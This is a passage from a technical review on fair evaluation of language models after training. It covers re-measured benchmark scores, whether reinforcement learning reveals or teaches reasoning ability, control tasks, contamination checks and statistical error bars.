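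Averaged over ten runs, Open-RS3's lead is 1.0 point with a standard error of about 2.1, so there is no sign of a real gain. DeepScaleR's lead is 8.3 points with a standard error of about 2.6, and the model also stayed ahead on AIME 2025. These standard errors cover only variation between runs on the same 30 questions. A different set of questions would add more uncertainty.

Tu and colleagues measured one model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, slightly above its reported AIME 2024 score, so not every published score was too high. They also caution that some of the differences between published and measured scores reflect a change of metric or decoding settings rather than mistakes.

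### Adapting the base and trained models

Wang and Heckel did the fourth step with Qwen2.5-Math at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They compared each base model with versions trained by several methods, including Oat-Zero, Qwen's instruction-tuned model and DeepSeek-R1-Distill. The 7B comparison also included SimpleRL-Zoo and LIMR. Every model received the same two-stage RL. The benchmarks were MATH500, OlympiadBench and the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests.

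Adapting the 7B base model to the task before testing it nearly removed the trained versions' published lead, which averaged 27.07 points, though DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its advantage. The adapted base model beat several of the trained versions, and the pattern was similar at 1.5B.

The most extreme case was a Llama model, Llama-3.2-3B-NuminaQA, and the version of it trained with the Oat-Zero method.

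| Benchmark and model | Published score (%) | After adaptation (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, base | 0.6 | 40.5 | +39.9 |
| MATH500, trained | 50.0 | 46.3 | −3.7 |
| MATH500, trained model's lead | 49.4 | 5.75 | −43.65 |
| OlympiadBench, base | 0.1 | 9.6 | +9.5 |
| OlympiadBench, trained | 14.7 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| OlympiadBench, trained model's lead | 14.6 | 2.9 | −11.7 |

A score of 0.6% means three correct answers out of 500, which is a very poor estimate of the ability of a model that reaches 40.5% after brief RL training. Most of the change in the lead on MATH500 came from the base model improving, but about 9% came from the trained model doing worse.

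If the trained model keeps its published score of 50.0%, its lead over the adapted base model grows from 5.75 to 9.5 points, which is still less than a fifth of the original lead. A small gap in points can be a fairly large relative difference on a hard test. On OlympiadBench, the trained model solved about 30% more problems than the base model even after both were adapted.

### Does a tie mean the training taught nothing?

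Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. Their results show that the published gains are unreliable, but there are several reasons to doubt the stronger conclusion that familiarity explains many of them.

The scores before adaptation came from other papers, with different prompts, graders and sampling, while Wang and Heckel measured all the scores after adaptation in their own set-up. The fall from 27 points to almost zero therefore combines the effects of adapting the models and of testing them all in the same way. Testing all the models in that set-up before adaptation would have separated the two effects.

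Hochlehnert and colleagues' results partly fill this gap. In their evaluation, the four trained 7B models in the earlier table scored 12 to 19 points higher than the base model on MATH500. Testing the models equally therefore did not remove this lead, and adaptation probably accounts for much of the rest. The comparison is indirect because the two evaluations used different prompts and sampling settings.

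Some trained models' scores fell, possibly because the published scores were too high, the new set-up suited those models less well, or the additional RL harmed them. If a trained model's lead shrinks because that model got worse, this is not evidence that the base model was equally capable all along.

Wang and Heckel limited answers to 3,072 tokens, or 2,500 on OlympiadBench. This suits Qwen2.5-Math, which can handle only about 4,000 tokens in total, but it may penalise models that reason at greater length. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that cutting off DeepSeek-R1-Distill's answers lowered its accuracy. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, its 7B version scored 52.3% on AIME 2024 and 39.0% on AIME 2025, far above every Qwen2.5-Math-7B model in the earlier table. DeepSeek-R1-Distill's advantage could therefore be larger than the one that remained in Wang and Heckel's test.

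The most serious difficulty is that the base model was adapted with RL, the training method behind many of the gains in question. As with the common training on mathematics problems, a tie could hide a real improvement, because adaptation may have given the base model the same improvement. This is a practical concern with majority-vote training, which its inventors proposed as a way to improve reasoning.

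Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that RL on a benchmark's training set produced nearly the same score as RL on its test set. If different kinds of RL lead to such similar scores, the benchmark may be unable to distinguish a better training method from a worse one, and a tie is little evidence of which model reasons better.

A single worked example in the prompt, without any training, recovered most of the gain on MATH500 at 7B, which is some evidence for the familiarity explanation. But familiarity with the format doesn't explain everything, since rewarding readable answers alone produced most but not all of the gain on MATH500 in Wang and colleagues' experiments with the 1.5B model.

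Several conclusions survive these objections:

- The 27-point average and the 49-point Llama gap are not measurements of improved reasoning, because the base models' published scores were far below what they could achieve.
- RL can still make a model more useful as released. A user who doesn't want to search for a better prompt benefits from a model that answers properly without one.
- Most of the more elaborate training methods in Wang and Heckel's comparison had little advantage over a short course of RL with one known answer. Researchers who propose a new method should show that it beats this cheap alternative.
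- Learning from a stronger model's outputs gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill an advantage that the same short course did not give the base model.

A better test of familiarity would use preparation that is less likely to teach mathematics. For example, researchers could train both models on questions from another subject, rewarding them only for finishing with a readable answer, and then compare them on new mathematics problems with a length limit that suits both. If the model with the reported gain still led, its lead would be much harder to attribute to the format. A tie would be stronger evidence that the gain was only familiarity than a tie produced by RL on the test questions themselves.

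## Telling ability that was revealed from ability that was taught

When training raises a model's score, the model may already have had the ability, or the training may have taught it. This is the main confound in training models before a test, because the score alone does not show which happened.

### Why there is no sharp line

If a model has an ability whenever it can produce the right answer at all, then every language model can do everything, because it gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, however small. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) runs into this problem because it counts an ability as new only if the original model could not solve the problem with any number of attempts, which no finite test can establish.

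Asking whether training added information also fails to separate revealed ability from taught ability. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that a well-posed mathematics question already determines its answer. Training can therefore only change whether the model can work that answer out.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) makes the distinction depend on how much sampling, search and training is allowed. A model's accessible support is the set of behaviours it can practically produce within those limits. Elicitation makes behaviours in this set more likely, and creation adds behaviours to it.

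Their analysis also explains how elicitation can produce a huge gain. Many RL methods reward good answers but penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. The ideal result of such training is

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here p₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, q(y) is its probability after training, R(y) is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 0.1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the model then answers correctly 96% of the time. Training only made an answer the model could already give more likely. If the original probability had been one in a trillion, it would still be negligible after the same training.

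Whether the 0.1% counts as an existing ability depends on how many samples the tester takes. The chance of seeing at least one correct answer is 6% with 64 samples and 64% with 1,024. Testers can ask four questions, none of which is decisive alone.

| Question | Suggests the ability was revealed | Suggests it was taught |
|---|---|---|
| How much training does the gain need? | Very few examples or changed weights | Many of either |
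| Does the untrained model ever find the answer? | Yes, within a realistic number of attempts | No |
| Does the gain reach material the training did not cover? | Yes | No |
| Does a model that should lack the ability gain as much? | No | Yes |

### How little training is enough

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) measured how few of a model's parameters need training to approach the performance of full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to 50% of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed, across model families, sizes and types of task.

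A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each hold at most 200 bytes, far too little for a body of knowledge, so whatever they changed must have relied on things the model could already do. The 95% figure is weaker evidence because 10,000 parameters could hold 20,000 bytes, or several pages of text. Gröger and colleagues trained constant vectors with about 40,000 parameters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and vectors of this kind could learn an arbitrary lookup table. A small number of trained parameters is therefore good evidence of elicitation only when they can hold far less than the task would require the model to store.

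Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the amount of learning in bits. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss on the correct label, which is the number of bits needed to encode that label using the model's predictions. They add these losses up and subtract what the same number of labels would cost under the finished model:

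EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ... + ℓₙ) − n · L

Excess description length (EDL) is calculated by taking the loss on each example just before the model trains on it, subtracting the finished model's average loss on test examples, and adding up the differences. Suppose two models both start at a loss of 2 bits per label and finish at 0.2 after 1,000 examples. If the first model's loss falls steadily over its first ten examples and then stays at 0.2, its EDL is about 9 bits. If the second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000, its EDL is about 900 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the second had to extract about a hundred times as much information from the data.

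One example can be enough if a model already has the skills it needs and only has to learn which to use. Donoway and colleagues note that the right answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4" or "a simple addition problem", and a single example shows which is wanted. This fits the earlier result that RL on one geometry problem doubled a small model's MATH500 score.

*Bits That Count*, the companion experimental paper, found that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level. When Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a skill such as multiplication in another notation, the information it later needed for the target task fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. In elicitation, EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows, whereas in teaching it can rise first, because the model needs several pieces of knowledge before it can generalise.

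Teaching can look like elicitation when the task uses a new format, because the model learns the format quickly and its loss drops early. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the tokens of the answer. EDL also depends on the training algorithm, and the theory so far covers supervised fine-tuning but not RL. A low EDL doesn't by itself show that the model already had the ability, because a model could learn a short new rule from very few bits.

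### Does the untrained model ever find the answer?

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a tester samples n answers to a question and c are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one correct answer out of ten, pass@5 is 1 − 126 ÷ 252, or 50%.

The ranking of two models can reverse as the number of attempts, k, grows. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while a trained version always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model leads by 60% to 5% on one attempt. From 18 attempts onwards the base model leads, and by 100 attempts it solves over 99% of the problems.

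In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared base or instruction-tuned models with versions trained further by RL, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

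The base model could solve almost every 2024 AIME problem that the RL model could solve. It also gave high probability to the RL model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. They concluded that RL makes a model better at sampling solutions it could already produce, and narrows the range of solutions it produces.

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, by contrast, was trained by distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs. It stayed well above its base model at every k, which suggests that the stronger model taught it something new. It was also the model that kept its lead in Wang and Heckel's experiments.

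Later results support the conclusion about RL. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after RL. When sampled 64 times, the base model answered each of the 29 correctly at least once. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

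Guessing can raise pass@k when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer 64% of the time. Models do not guess at random, but they can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a sample only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL-trained version, and used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge each solution several times. Under ordinary pass@k the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter measure the RL model scored clearly higher on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024.

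They also explain how rewarding a model only for correct answers can improve its reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time, unsound reasoning gives it 20% of the time, and 30% of the model's attempts use sound reasoning. The average reward is then 0.41. In GRPO, sound attempts get an average advantage of about +1.0 and unsound ones about −0.4, so training favours sound reasoning.

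This is a serious but limited objection to the mathematics results. The RL model had no clear advantage on MATH500 or AMC 2023, where the base model soon found correct solutions, and none on Minerva. The judge was a reasoning model, so it may have been biased toward solutions in the style that RL produces. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand, but far from all.

In a smaller check by hand, Yue and colleagues had found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems their base model solved. For the hardest AIME problems, the count was five of six, excluding one unclear case. Guessing is also unlikely to explain their programming results, because a program must pass a set of tests. On programming, however, Wen and colleagues cite contrary evidence from AceReason-Nemotron, an RL-trained model that kept a lead over its starting model on a recent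 benchmark.

Unsound reasoning can just as easily make a model look as if it has gained a new ability when it hasn't. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) reports that RL with altered prompts raised pass@k at large k on recent AIME problems. But the researchers examined 239 solutions with correct answers and judged that 96.7% used unsound reasoning. The base model also reached correct answers this way. Testers who use pass@k should therefore read a sample of the successful answers to the hardest questions, or choose tasks that are hard to pass by luck.

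### Sharpening old skills and combining them

Ordinary RL has difficulty going beyond what a model can already do. If all the sampled answers to a problem are wrong, they get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems where the model most needs to learn. But all the problems train the same weights, so practice on easier ones may make a first correct answer on a harder one more likely.

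Some longer or better-organised RL does seem to teach new abilities. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) cites ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged RL training, as evidence that RL can extend a model's abilities on puzzles where the base model does poorly. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL also reported some loss in pass@k. *RL Grokking Recipe* then ran a cleaner test on artificial programming problems designed to need an unfamiliar strategy. After RL in several stages, the model solved every problem in one family of these problems. It is unlikely to have done so by remembering similar problems, because these were artificial.

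Other evidence that training adds new ability uses too few attempts to be convincing. *KARL* (2026) trained agents to search for information, and the best of two attempts after training beat the best of 16 before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to a model partway through pretraining and raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. Yue and colleagues' base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained models, so the original models in these two papers might also have caught up if given more attempts.

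*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL builds new abilities by improving steps the model can already do and joining them into longer solutions. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right half the time solves the whole problem about 0.1% of the time. If training raises accuracy on each step to 95%, the model solves it 60% of the time. A tester who sampled the untrained model 256 times on each such problem would see no correct solution for 78% of them, and might conclude that the training had taught something new.

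Both sides of the debate could describe this change correctly. RL sharpened old skills, because the model could already do every step, but it also added a useful new ability, because the full solution had been out of practical reach. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that RL sharpens a model on tasks where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability. The evidence for sharpening is stronger for short RL on one kind of problem, which is what a tester would normally use.

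### Does the gain reach new material?

Training that taught a model particular facts should help most on questions about those facts, while training that revealed an existing ability should also help on subjects it did not cover. By the same reasoning, Gröger and colleagues say that a constant vector has actualized an ability if it works on inputs the model did not see in training, and that the model has memorised the answers if the gain holds only for inputs it did see.

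A tester can apply this by training on some subjects and testing on others. If the training questions cover a tenth of a test's subjects and teach enough to raise scores on those subjects by 30 points, the overall score would rise by only 3 points. A gain of 25 points spread evenly over all the subjects would need another explanation, such as familiarity with the format.

However, a general method can also carry over to new material. One arbitrary task in Gröger and colleagues' study was a cipher that replaced the first letter of a word. Pretraining could not have determined that rule, yet a model that learns it can apply it to words it has not practised on. Success on new subjects is therefore evidence against memorised facts, but not against a newly taught method, such as a way of laying out algebra.

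### Rewards that carry no information

A more direct approach is to train a model without telling it which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues did this with random rewards and reported large gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), models from other families, Llama and OLMo 2, gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama, and found that rewarding wrong majority answers also raised Qwen's score.

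The standardised evaluation showed that the low starting score inflated these gains, but a real gain from random rewards would be hard to attribute to teaching. Researchers disagree about what would cause it. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping, GRPO's limit on each change to the model, favours behaviour that was already likely, such as Qwen's tendency to reason in code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains to contamination. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations and argues that random rewards harm stronger models less because those models produce fewer wrong answers to reinforce.

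Mao and colleagues tested the method on OLMo-2-7B, using versions saved during its training and newly generated arithmetic problems. They gave each version 500 steps of RL with either correct or random rewards. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither reward helped. At the end of pretraining, accuracy started at 2.5%, and correct rewards raised it by an average of 79.5 points, compared with 4.3 for random rewards. After another 5 billion tokens of more selective data, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points, because four of the eight runs improved greatly.

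The number of wrong answers available to reinforce cannot fully explain this difference. When the researchers trained the last two versions on the same answers with the same random rewards, the later version still gained more. It gained 13.7 points with one set of answers and 4.5 with the other, while the earlier version gained 2.9 and 0.6.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best of 32 runs, the score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They acknowledge that the model may simply have learned a more reliable way of producing answers.

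They define a model's reachability as the highest expected score that any procedure in an allowed set can produce within a stated training budget. When the allowed procedures never use the correct answers, the average result of random-reward training is a lower bound on reachability. The bound uses the average rather than the best run because choosing the best run by its score uses the correct answers.

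A gain from random rewards is good evidence that a model already had the ability, but the lack of a gain says little about whether it did. The OLMo model could have had the ability at the end of pretraining without random rewards bringing it out, or the correct rewards could have taught it. The method is also too erratic for routine use. Across 12 versions from the later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

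### Control tasks

Researchers who study the internals of language models have faced a similar problem for years. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's internal state. If the probe succeeds, the model may represent that property, or the probe may just have learned the task itself, a possibility Hewitt and Liang raised in 2019.

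They designed a control task in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels could have learned most of the real task by itself.

Testers can adapt this design with three controls:

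1. Train the model on an arbitrary rule in the same format, such as a table that assigns each word a letter. The gain indicates how much this amount of training can teach. The rule must be the same in training and testing. If every label is independently random, there is nothing to generalise, and even a powerful training method will show no gain.
2. Train the model on the real questions with their answers shuffled, then test it on the real task. Any gain cannot have come from learning which answers are right. Keep the training short, because a long course would teach the model to guess. Rewarding any readable answer is a gentler alternative.
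3. Give the real training to a much weaker model, preferably an early version of the same one. If it gains as much, the training can probably teach the task.

In this invented example, a tester uses 500 training examples for a four-option science test.

| Training | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test, correct answers | 40 | 72 | 32 |
| Model under test, shuffled answers | 40 | 62 | 22 |
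| Early version, correct answers | 26 | 34 | 8 |
| Model under test, arbitrary rule | 25 | 30 | 5 |

The model gained about 22 of the 32 points without any information about the right answers, so it probably had that ability already. The source of the other 10 is uncertain. The gains of 8 points for the early version and 5 on the arbitrary rule show that 500 examples can teach something, and suggest that much of the 10 could be new learning. If shuffled answers had added only 3 points and the early version had gained 30, teaching would better explain most of the gain.

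A weaker model used as a control should lack the ability being tested. Gröger and colleagues added a constant vector to versions of OLMo-2-7B saved during pretraining. This raised the text classification accuracy of the version trained on only 9 billion tokens from 57% to 86%. On science questions, the adapted versions did no better than always giving the most common answer until pretraining reached 105 billion tokens. The 9-billion-token version would therefore be a reasonable control for a science test but a bad one for text classification, which it can already do.

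A weak model may also gain less because it learns more slowly. Mao and colleagues applied the same RL with correct rewards to two OLMo versions that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic. One reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. The second version may have had more hidden ability, or it may have been better prepared to learn. Comparing different kinds of training helps distinguish these explanations. When Gröger and colleagues trained the 9-billion-token version to write in 42 non-Latin scripts, LoRA succeeded with at least 40 of them and a constant vector with at most 8. By 105 billion tokens, the two methods did about equally well. LoRA had apparently taught the earlier version something that the constant vector could not yet bring out.

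To compare two models, the tester has to run the controls on both. Suppose the model in the invented example finishes 6 points ahead of a rival after the same training. Because 10 points of its own gain are uncertain, that lead does not show that it was more able before the training.

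## Checking for leaks, unequal fit and chance, and reporting the result

Control tasks help a tester judge how much a model learned from the training. The tester needs separate checks to find out whether leaked test answers affected the scores, whether the training suited one model better than another, and whether a difference in scores is due to chance. The tester has to plan most of these checks before training starts.

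### Overlap between the training data and the test

A training set can contain test questions or reworded copies of them. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately leaked questions to measure how much this can raise scores. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on reasoning examples from a stronger model, with and without examples made from half the questions in six benchmarks. The model averaged 38.4% without the leaked questions and 47.2% with them. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the averages were 33.3% and 40.7%.

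After both Qwen versions were trained with RL on clean questions, the version with the leak still scored higher, at 45.6% versus 40.5%. Testers therefore cannot count on further training to remove the advantage from a leak.

Adding the same questions to a short RL run after clean SFT made no significant difference. In RL the model gets only the question and a reward, so it has no written solution to copy. A longer run might have had more effect.

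The usual sign of a leak is a gain concentrated on test questions that resemble training examples. Testers can search for long runs of words shared by the training and test sets, then read the closest matches to catch rewordings. To check the search, they can plant a few reworded test questions in a copy of the training data and see whether it finds them. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar design to test leak-detection methods. The researchers mixed half the AIME questions from 2024 and 2025 into a large RL training set, so they knew exactly which ones the model had practised.

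The remedy is to delete the matching training examples and train again. If retraining costs too much, the tester can leave the affected questions out of the score.

### Practising on test questions without their answers

Wang and Heckel tested whether their RL method merely fits models to the unlabelled test questions by splitting MATH500 at random into two halves of 250 questions. They trained 11 models on one half and scored them on both. Scores on the two halves were almost perfectly correlated, and those on the held-out half were only slightly lower.

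This is good evidence against severe overfitting on MATH500, but it leaves several possibilities open:

- The researchers used a learning rate of 0.000001 in the second stage, a fifth of the rate in their main MATH500 runs. Gentler training is less likely to fit individual questions.
- Nine of the 11 models were Qwen models, and none had more than about 3 billion parameters.
- A random split can leave one half a few points harder than the other for every model, which could hide a small amount of fitting.
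- The check did not cover AIME, where the method goes through 60 questions about 20 times each. Fitting is more likely there.
- Both halves come from the same public benchmark. If a model memorised all of MATH500 in pretraining, the training could revive those memories on both halves equally.

Testers can deal with most of these problems by training one copy of the model on the first half of the questions and scoring it on the second, then doing the reverse with a fresh copy. Every question is then scored using a copy that wasn't trained on it, and differences in difficulty between the halves cancel out. This takes roughly twice as much training and doesn't correct for anything the model memorised during pretraining.

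### Answers memorised in pretraining

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tested for such memorization by giving models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue. A model that was not trained on a problem should rarely reproduce the rest word for word. The table shows the percentage of problems each model completed exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
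| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the unfinished MATH500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench, which was released after the model. Qwen had almost certainly seen much of MATH500 in pretraining.

That does not show that adaptation revives the memories. To test this, the researchers generated arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps, which no model could have memorised. On these problems, RL with correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, but random rewards gave no reliable gain. Random rewards had raised Qwen's score on MATH500, so the researchers concluded that the rewards had helped it retrieve memorised answers on that benchmark.

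The contrast is suggestive, but novelty is not the only difference between long arithmetic and competition mathematics. The researchers also had to give partial credit for near misses, because the models almost never matched the long decimal answers exactly. Mao and colleagues later got gains from random rewards with an OLMo model on freshly generated arithmetic, so memorised test items cannot be the only cause of such gains.

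Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the model for signs that it was retrieving memorized answers. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with incorrect rewards, it became better at predicting the answers to MATH500 problems but worse at predicting the full text of problem and answer. Llama and OLMo models became worse at both. The researchers could also raise or lower Qwen's performance on the contaminated benchmarks by scaling certain internal components. However, they counted every question that changed from wrong to right as leaked, and better formatting could explain some of those changes. Qwen also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers attribute this improvement partly to format, so a single training run can apparently improve both formatting and recall of memorized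 answers.

The most direct evidence comes from a controlled leak in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026). The study continued the pretraining of four small Qwen and Gemma models on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the test questions from GSM8K and MBPP, a programming benchmark, were inserted five times into the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated versions' scores jumped, then fell almost to the level of the clean versions as pretraining continued.

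The researchers then trained both copies on the benchmarks' ordinary training sets, which contained no test questions. The contaminated copies moved ahead again, usually by 2 to 4 points. After SFT, the advantage appeared only on the leaked benchmarks. After RL, a smaller advantage also appeared on similar benchmarks that had not leaked, perhaps because the leaked items were useful practice in the test's exact format. Larger models gained more from memory after SFT, so the effect of a leak does not necessarily cancel out when comparing models that have all seen it.

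The error bars in this study exclude variation between training runs, and the largest model had only 4 billion parameters, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, two models can score the same when tested directly, and then identical training on clean data can put the one that had already seen test answers ahead. This error of 2 to 4 points is smaller than the biases of 7 and 19 points that giving every model the same training removed in the 56-model study, but it is enough to reverse a close comparison.

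Before adapting the models, a tester should check how often each one can complete unfinished test questions. A high completion rate is strong evidence of a leak, but a low rate is only weak evidence against one. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that such outside tests can miss items that appeared only a few times in the training data, and that a developer can train a model not to reveal that data.

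Comparing gains on old and new questions is a better test. If adaptation raises a model's score by 12 points on a public test and by 11 on newly written questions of the same kind and difficulty, memory probably contributed little. If the gain on the new questions is only 4 points, the tester should rank the models on those questions instead of the public test.

### When one recipe suits some models better

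The same training settings can improve one model and harm another. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned most of the smaller models in their study with a learning rate of 0.00002. At that rate, benchmark accuracy fell for the Qwen 2 models, Gemma 7B, OLMo 7B, OLMo 1.7 7B and Llama 3 8B, so they retrained those models at a tenth of the rate.

All of those models belonged to the newer group. If the researchers had used one rate for every model, they would have lowered the newer models' scores and made the older ones look better by comparison. The training loss fell for every model in the study, so the researchers could not have detected the problem from it.

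Changing the learning rate only for models that had visibly failed could still have left some newer models at a disadvantage. The researchers' check with five learning rates, described earlier, addresses this for MMLU. They chose the newer models' rates by test score, which favours those models, and still found them only half a point ahead. They did not repeat the check for GSM8K. Fine-tuning all the models had already taken about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, compared with about 400 for evaluating them.

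If a model's score falls after training, or rises much less than other models' scores, the training recipe may not have suited it. The remedy is to try a short list of learning rates for every model and choose between them using validation questions, as the train-before-test study did.

RL can produce even larger differences between models. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same RL training, Qwen scored about 60% and Llama about 30%.

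Qwen already tended to check its work and abandon failed attempts, which Llama rarely did. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of this behavior, the same RL brought it up to Qwen's level. Examples with wrong solutions worked just as well, so the improvement did not depend on correct answers. Examples filled with placeholder text left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone did not explain the improvement either.

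The 30-point difference is a real difference in how the two models respond to that RL recipe, but it is badly misleading as a measure of what either model could reach on Countdown, because a little preparation removed it. Two small models and one game are too few to show how common such differences are. A tester who uses RL should run at least one comparison with a short SFT stage before RL, and should not name a winner if the models' ranking changes.

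### Lost skills and ceilings

Training on one task can weaken a model at others. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, RL strengthened Llama's habits of checking and backtracking but weakened two others it had just learned, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. When Kocyigit and Yildirim first continued pretraining on web text alone, their models became much worse at mathematics and programming.

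One fine-tuning recipe can also produce higher scores than another on one mathematics test and lower scores on others. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared OpenThinker and OpenThinker2, which other researchers had fine-tuned from the same Qwen model. OpenThinker2 scored higher on AIME 2024 (53.0% to 30.5%) but lower on MATH500 (81.6% to 88.3%) and OlympiadBench (46.9% to 55.6%). Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that OpenThinker2's developers chose training data to suit the benchmarks they planned to report.

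Testers should therefore adapt a fresh copy of the model for each benchmark instead of adapting one copy repeatedly. They should also score each adapted copy on an unrelated test. If a copy's score on that test has fallen sharply, the training was probably too aggressive, and gentler training might change the main result too.

Another problem is that differences in points shrink when training pushes scores close to 100%, as Hochlehnert and colleagues' results for two sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill illustrate.

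| Benchmark | 1.5B model (%) | 7B model (%) | Difference (points) | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.9 | 94.1 | 9.2 | 1.04 |
| AIME 2024 | 28.7 | 52.3 | 23.6 | 1.00 |

The larger model's lead on MATH500 looks less than half as big as its lead on AIME when measured in points, but the two leads are almost the same in log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

This can make common training look more effective than it was. Suppose two models score 40% and 60%, and training raises both by the same amount in log odds. When the weaker one reaches 90%, the stronger one will be at about 95%. The difference has shrunk from 20 points to 5, although the gap in log odds is unchanged. A tester who sees a lead shrink as both scores approach 100% should also calculate it in log odds and, if possible, repeat the comparison on harder questions. Mislabelled questions can also keep scores from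 reaching 100%, so scores may start to crowd together well below that.

### How much could be chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from all the questions a tester could have asked. For a score p on n questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

At a score of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25 ÷ 30), or 9.1 points, on AIME's 30 questions and √(0.25 ÷ 500), or 2.2 points, on MATH500's 500 questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which gives about 32% to 68% on AIME and 46% to 54% on MATH500.

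When two models answer the same questions, their difference is usually more precise than these figures suggest, because both tend to find the same questions hard. If their results have a correlation of ρ,

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B)

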